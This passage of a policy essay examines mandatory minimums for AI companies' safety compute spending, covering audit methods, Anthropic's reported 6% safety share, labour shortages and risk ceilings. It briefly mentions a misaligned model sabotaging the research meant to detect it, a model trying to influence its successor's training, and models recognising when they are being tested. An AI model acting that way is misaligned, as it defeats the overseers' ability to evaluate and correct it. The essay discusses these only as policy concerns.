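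Safety is probably harder to separate from capability in research itself. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and the company to know far more about it than the regulator does. The group also describes an alternative to its publication rule that keeps the research private. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its leading models. The government would adjust the floor accordingly.

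The alternative would let safety teams work on a company's real systems without leaking secrets. But auditors would have to estimate an insight's value before anyone had used it, which seems at least as hard as deciding whether the project was safety research.

### What an auditor can see

Total compute is the easiest thing to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives outside estimates of the capacity that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research, training and serving models. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the capacity a company uses differs from the capacity it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. An auditor with access to invoices and cloud contracts could presumably produce more accurate figures.

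Distinguishing training from customer use is harder but possible. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Gan cites both works to support enforcing a compute split, but warns that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than distinguishing training from customer use.

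*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a more sceptical opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the 1963 nuclear test treaty, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. This is a serious problem for an agreement between rival governments, but it matters less for a domestic spending floor because a regulator can send auditors inside.

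Training and use have become harder to tell apart inside an AI company, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks, grading the attempts and training on the best ones. Most of that computing goes to running the model, as it would for a customer. A developer could also pay another firm to run the developer's model as a customer and send back the results as training data. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

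The most detailed plan for checking purpose comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November. It works as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it used and what code or data it involved.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability.
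3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as having little effect on capability.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In one invented example, capability research takes 64% of compute, other research takes 4%, and classifiers that detect misuse take another 4%. A company that counted the other research as safety work could report a safety share of 4%, or 8% if it also counted the classifiers.

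Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat this basic version. They claim that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research but not a small minimum for safety research. The error would be larger than the 4% that goes to other research in their example, so a company could report that 4% without doing any of the research.

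By late 2026, nobody had shown that such a system works at a leading developer. Fist and colleagues still listed verification among the technologies the government should accelerate. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside the companies would be enough for domestic rules. It suggests testing a safety minimum of 5–20% to work out the details. Cryptographic proofs and devices that monitor network traffic could help later, especially between countries that don't trust each other.

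### Safety's share today

Anthropic's accounts don't show how much of its compute goes to safety, but the company published a figure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety from 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists examples of what the company counted: alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

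The 6% excludes compute for serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that research and internal use accounted for at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, safety therefore accounted for about 4% of all compute spending, or roughly $360 million over the six months. A rule requiring at least 5% for safety would have added about $90 million. A 25% minimum would have required more than six times what the company was spending on safety.

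Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimate conservative and warns that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. A figure from a single week can also mislead. If safety uses 6 of 100 units of computing and a training run using 40 units ends, safety's share rises to 10% even though the amount of safety work has not changed. A legal minimum for safety's share would therefore need to be measured over at least a year.

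The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to classify academic articles by subject and estimated that about 2% of those on AI from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. This figure excludes work that companies keep private and gives minor and important papers equal weight.

Estimates of the workforce are rougher. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted organisation by organisation and estimated that the field had about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other roles. He had to guess how many of a large company's employees work on safety, and he missed people in organisations he didn't list. The number has probably grown since. The 100 or more employees whom Anthropic moved to safety projects in late 2026 would equal at least a sixth of his technical total, though some of them work on security, which his count may not include.

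### Whether new money would raise output or pay

A developer can buy chips within months if it has the money, but experienced safety researchers are scarce. Suppose a spending floor makes companies double their spending on these researchers' salaries, and a 10% rise in pay attracts only about 5% more researchers. Pay then rises by 59% and the number of researchers by only 26%. If researchers responded four times as strongly to pay, their number would rise by 59% and their pay by 26%.

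Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that American government spending on research substantially raised the pay of scientists and engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the spending produced could be 30–50% too high, because they ignored the increase in pay. His study covered established professions, so AI safety may differ. Capability researchers already have many of the necessary skills and could switch quickly, which would limit the rise in pay. Other recruits would need years of training, so announcing a spending floor well in advance and raising it gradually should produce more research per dollar than imposing it suddenly.

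Extra compute can't fully make up for a shortage of people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for progress in AI software:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If safety research followed the same formula, quadrupling its compute without adding researchers would raise its output by about 87%, while quadrupling both would quadruple its output. The formula was not meant for safety research and its exponents are only estimates, but a floor that covers compute alone would probably have diminishing returns.

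AI can also supply the labour in the formula. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour, far less than an experienced researcher costs.

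This could ease the shortage considerably for some kinds of research. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in an ordinary week, so the result shows that developers can buy many more hours of research, not that the agents were better researchers per hour. Agents also need chips to run on and to test their ideas, and a compute floor would supply those chips. Automated research therefore strengthens the case for measuring a floor in compute instead of staff.

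The demonstration is weaker evidence about research that has no obvious way to score results. The agents could tell whether an idea had narrowed the gap, but nobody has a comparable measure for whether a much more capable model is hiding its intentions. People also have to choose the problem and check the answer, so experienced researchers may become more valuable as agents produce more results for them to examine. A model that did not share its developer's aims could sabotage research meant to detect that mismatch, a danger that AI Futures Project also raises.

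Automation speeds up capability research too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of whether it helps capability research more than safety research. In Anthropic's July figures, safety research received about 12% of the compute for research driven by AI, twice its share of all research compute. Safety researchers at that company, at least, don't seem to have been slower to use AI agents. But the figures cover only one week and don't show what the agents achieved.

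### Research whose benefits go to competitors

A company has less reason to pay for research that also helps its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this leaves exploratory safety research underfunded. Suppose a new method of controlling AI systems would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected accident costs. The method is worth $200 million to the industry, but no single developer would pay for it, because the other four could easily copy it once it was published and the inventor would recover little from them.

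The argument is weaker for safety work that customers notice, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, because competition already encourages it. Trout also separates small improvements to established methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, from research into fundamentally different ways to build safe systems. Companies have refined the established methods extensively. Nobody knows whether the more fundamental research will succeed, and its costs come long before any benefit.

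Trout argues that safety research is neglected, citing a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted it to have higher priority. This is suggestive, but experts often want more research, and the survey can't show how much more would be worth the cost.

Companies also have a reason to help each other, because a disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them, though each would still prefer the others to pay. Trout describes how owners of American nuclear plants realised that they were "hostages of each other" and began policing safety across the industry, but only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and with the backing of federal regulators.

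A spending floor alone does not ensure that a company funds the safety projects that help others most, because the company still chooses the projects. Requiring it to publish its research would share the benefits but would not give it a reason to choose those projects.

Trout considers public grants essential for this reason. The argument, like Popp's conclusion about energy research, supports spending public money on work far from commercial use. It also implies that recipients should publish their findings.

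Trout also suggests requiring the leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophes through a company they own together. In the example above, the shared insurer could charge each developer $20 million and save each of them $40 million. The insurer would have a direct interest in finding the method because it would pay for accidents. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in such a law, though he says it did not fund the research. He also acknowledges that insurers wouldn't fund speculative ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. That leaves the most exploratory work to public grants.

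### Requiring results instead of spending

A government could instead adopt the risk ceiling that AI Futures Project prefers and let developers decide how to stay below it. The group's example is a limit of about 1% a month on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, based on a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Even this limit is loose, because three companies that each stayed at 1% a month would together reach a cumulative risk of about 42% after 18 months.

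The large advantage of a risk ceiling over a spending floor is that it rewards anything that reduces danger. If a company caught a model trying to influence the training of its successor, the best response might be to stop using that model. This would be expensive but would not count as safety research. A ceiling would also favour a slower design whose reasoning people can follow. Unlike a floor, it would let a company keep the savings from cheaper methods.

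The weakness is that an assessor can't observe a 1% monthly risk of something that has never happened, and two competent assessors' estimates could differ by a factor of ten. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to manipulate in this way. Safety tests have problems besides scores that rise with capability. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that a model's potential to detect that it is being tested is a "significant limitation" on assessing its safety.

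Rules on results therefore seem best for harms that inspectors can count or reproduce. A regulator could fine a developer each time its agents broke into an outside system, or hire hackers to try to steal the developer's model weights. The developer would decide how much to spend on prevention, and the law would not need to define safety spending. There may be no result to require for research on dangers that nobody has yet observed, so a government would have to fund that research itself or require companies to fund it.
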